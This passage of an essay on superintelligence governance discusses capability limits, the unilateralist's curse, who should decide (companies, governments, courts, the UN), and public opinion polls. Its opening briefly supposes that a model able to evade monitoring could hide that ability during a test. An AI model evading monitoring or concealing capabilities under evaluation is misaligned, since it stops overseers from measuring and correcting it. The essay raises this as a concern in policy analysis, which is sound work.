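Kaplan would also track the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He wants outside auditors to work inside the companies. The three measures are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to turn into a single number, and a model that can evade monitoring might be able to hide that ability during a test.

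Computing power is easier to count, but it is still hard to use as a limit. California's frontier model law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Faisal, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had needed fewer operations than that.

Larsen and colleagues would still adopt a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party judged whether companies complied. They expect people to notice the crudest cheating and improve the rule. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, and could then leap ahead when the limit ended. This seems a fair judgement. An imperfect limit that gains some months is useful if people understand that it won't hold completely, but it could be worse than nothing if governments treated it as the whole solution.

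OpenAI's essay leaves out the same third party. It says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that exceeded that limit.

### Who "we" are

The "we" in the saying is vague, and "society" has no formal way to make a decision. For most technologies this matters little, because a country that bans embryo editing can coexist with one that permits it. But with superintelligence, one builder's decision might bind everyone.

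If each company decides for itself whether to build superintelligence, the most optimistic one has too much influence. Suppose ten companies could each build a superintelligence, and that doing so would be a disaster. Each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Even if every company is careful and honest, the group is reckless unless its members agree to be bound by a joint decision.

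The companies know the most about the technology. Until November, outsiders had not seen the loss figures that Pachocki and Kaplan published. But no outsider has authorised the companies to take this risk, and OpenAI has acknowledged this. *Governance of superintelligence* said in 2023 that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, and that the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. OpenAI then gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with ways of consulting the public. More than three years later, no such mechanism constrains the company.

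People inside AI companies may also want different things from people outside them. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) argues that utilitarians at these companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. It is unclear how many employees think this way, but even those who sincerely do have no right to risk everyone else's lives for it.

Even a company's own rules may not settle who decides. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had a legal duty to put the company's mission before profit, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman because it did not trust him to be candid. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the authority to dismiss him but not the power to make the decision last. O'Sullivan concludes that the episode was about profit, though loyalty to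 Altman probably mattered too.

Governments can stop AI development within their own borders, since they can close a data centre and jail people who reopen it, and some of them answer to voters. They know less than the companies do, although auditors with real access could narrow that gap. A harder problem is that governments, like the companies, are competing. Altman and Brockman note that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security, and a president who expects to win the race to build superintelligence is a poor judge of whether it should be built. The United States also has only about 4 per cent of the world's people. Even if its voters can accept a risk for themselves, it is hard to see how they could accept it for people in other countries.

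Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other nonprofits have asked a court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, Claims Journal reported. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity as evidence.

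A lawsuit has some advantages over an open letter. Courts can order companies to hand over documents and make executives testify under oath, and a judge has to give reasons for the result. The chief executives' public warnings also make it hard for the companies to call the danger fanciful. But the warnings don't prove that anyone broke the law, and a company could say that it gave them because it was being careful. A judge would also have to stretch a statute about unfair business to decide a question about humanity's future. If the plaintiffs won, the order would bind the five companies but not laboratories in China.

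International bodies come closest to representing everyone at risk. In September Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. But the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, each have a veto there, so the Council can restrain them only if both agree. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, but its resolutions, like its declaration on cloning, are usually not binding. A treaty with inspectors, like the one on chemical weapons, would have more force, but it would also need both governments' support.

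On 30 October 2026, according to Catholic World News, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that people already know many of the ethical principles AI needs but lack the institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, and that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility.

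The pope is right that another statement of principles would add little. The principle that being able to build something doesn't justify building it was already familiar when Hinton gave in to the appeal of discovery. But known principles don't settle this case as easily as the pope's remark suggests, because Bostrom and MIRI both want to save lives and disagree about how. An institution would have to choose between their positions, not just apply principles everyone accepts. The pope can persuade many of the world's 1.4 billion Catholics, but he has no inspectors to check compliance.

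The second condition in the Statement on Superintelligence is public support. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. About 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz contrasts this with the 5 per cent who supported the status quo. The 64 per cent combines people who would accept development once it is proven safe with people who would never accept it, and the institute that paid for the poll also campaigns for the statement.

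Other polls had similar results. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed about 2,300 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60 per cent favoured a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. That spring Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about a trade-off between rules and speed. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. Gallup's question is the most informative of the three because it includes a drawback, although slower progress is a mild one. None of the polls asked people to weigh the danger against cures that might come too late for their parents. They also don't measure opinion in China or India, where more than a third of humanity lives.

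Polls record what people think before they have studied a subject. Panels of residents in many countries, like the one that studied recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would test "strong public buy-in" much better. But the riskier experiments in Cambridge stopped while the panel deliberated, and work toward superintelligence would not stop for a panel today.
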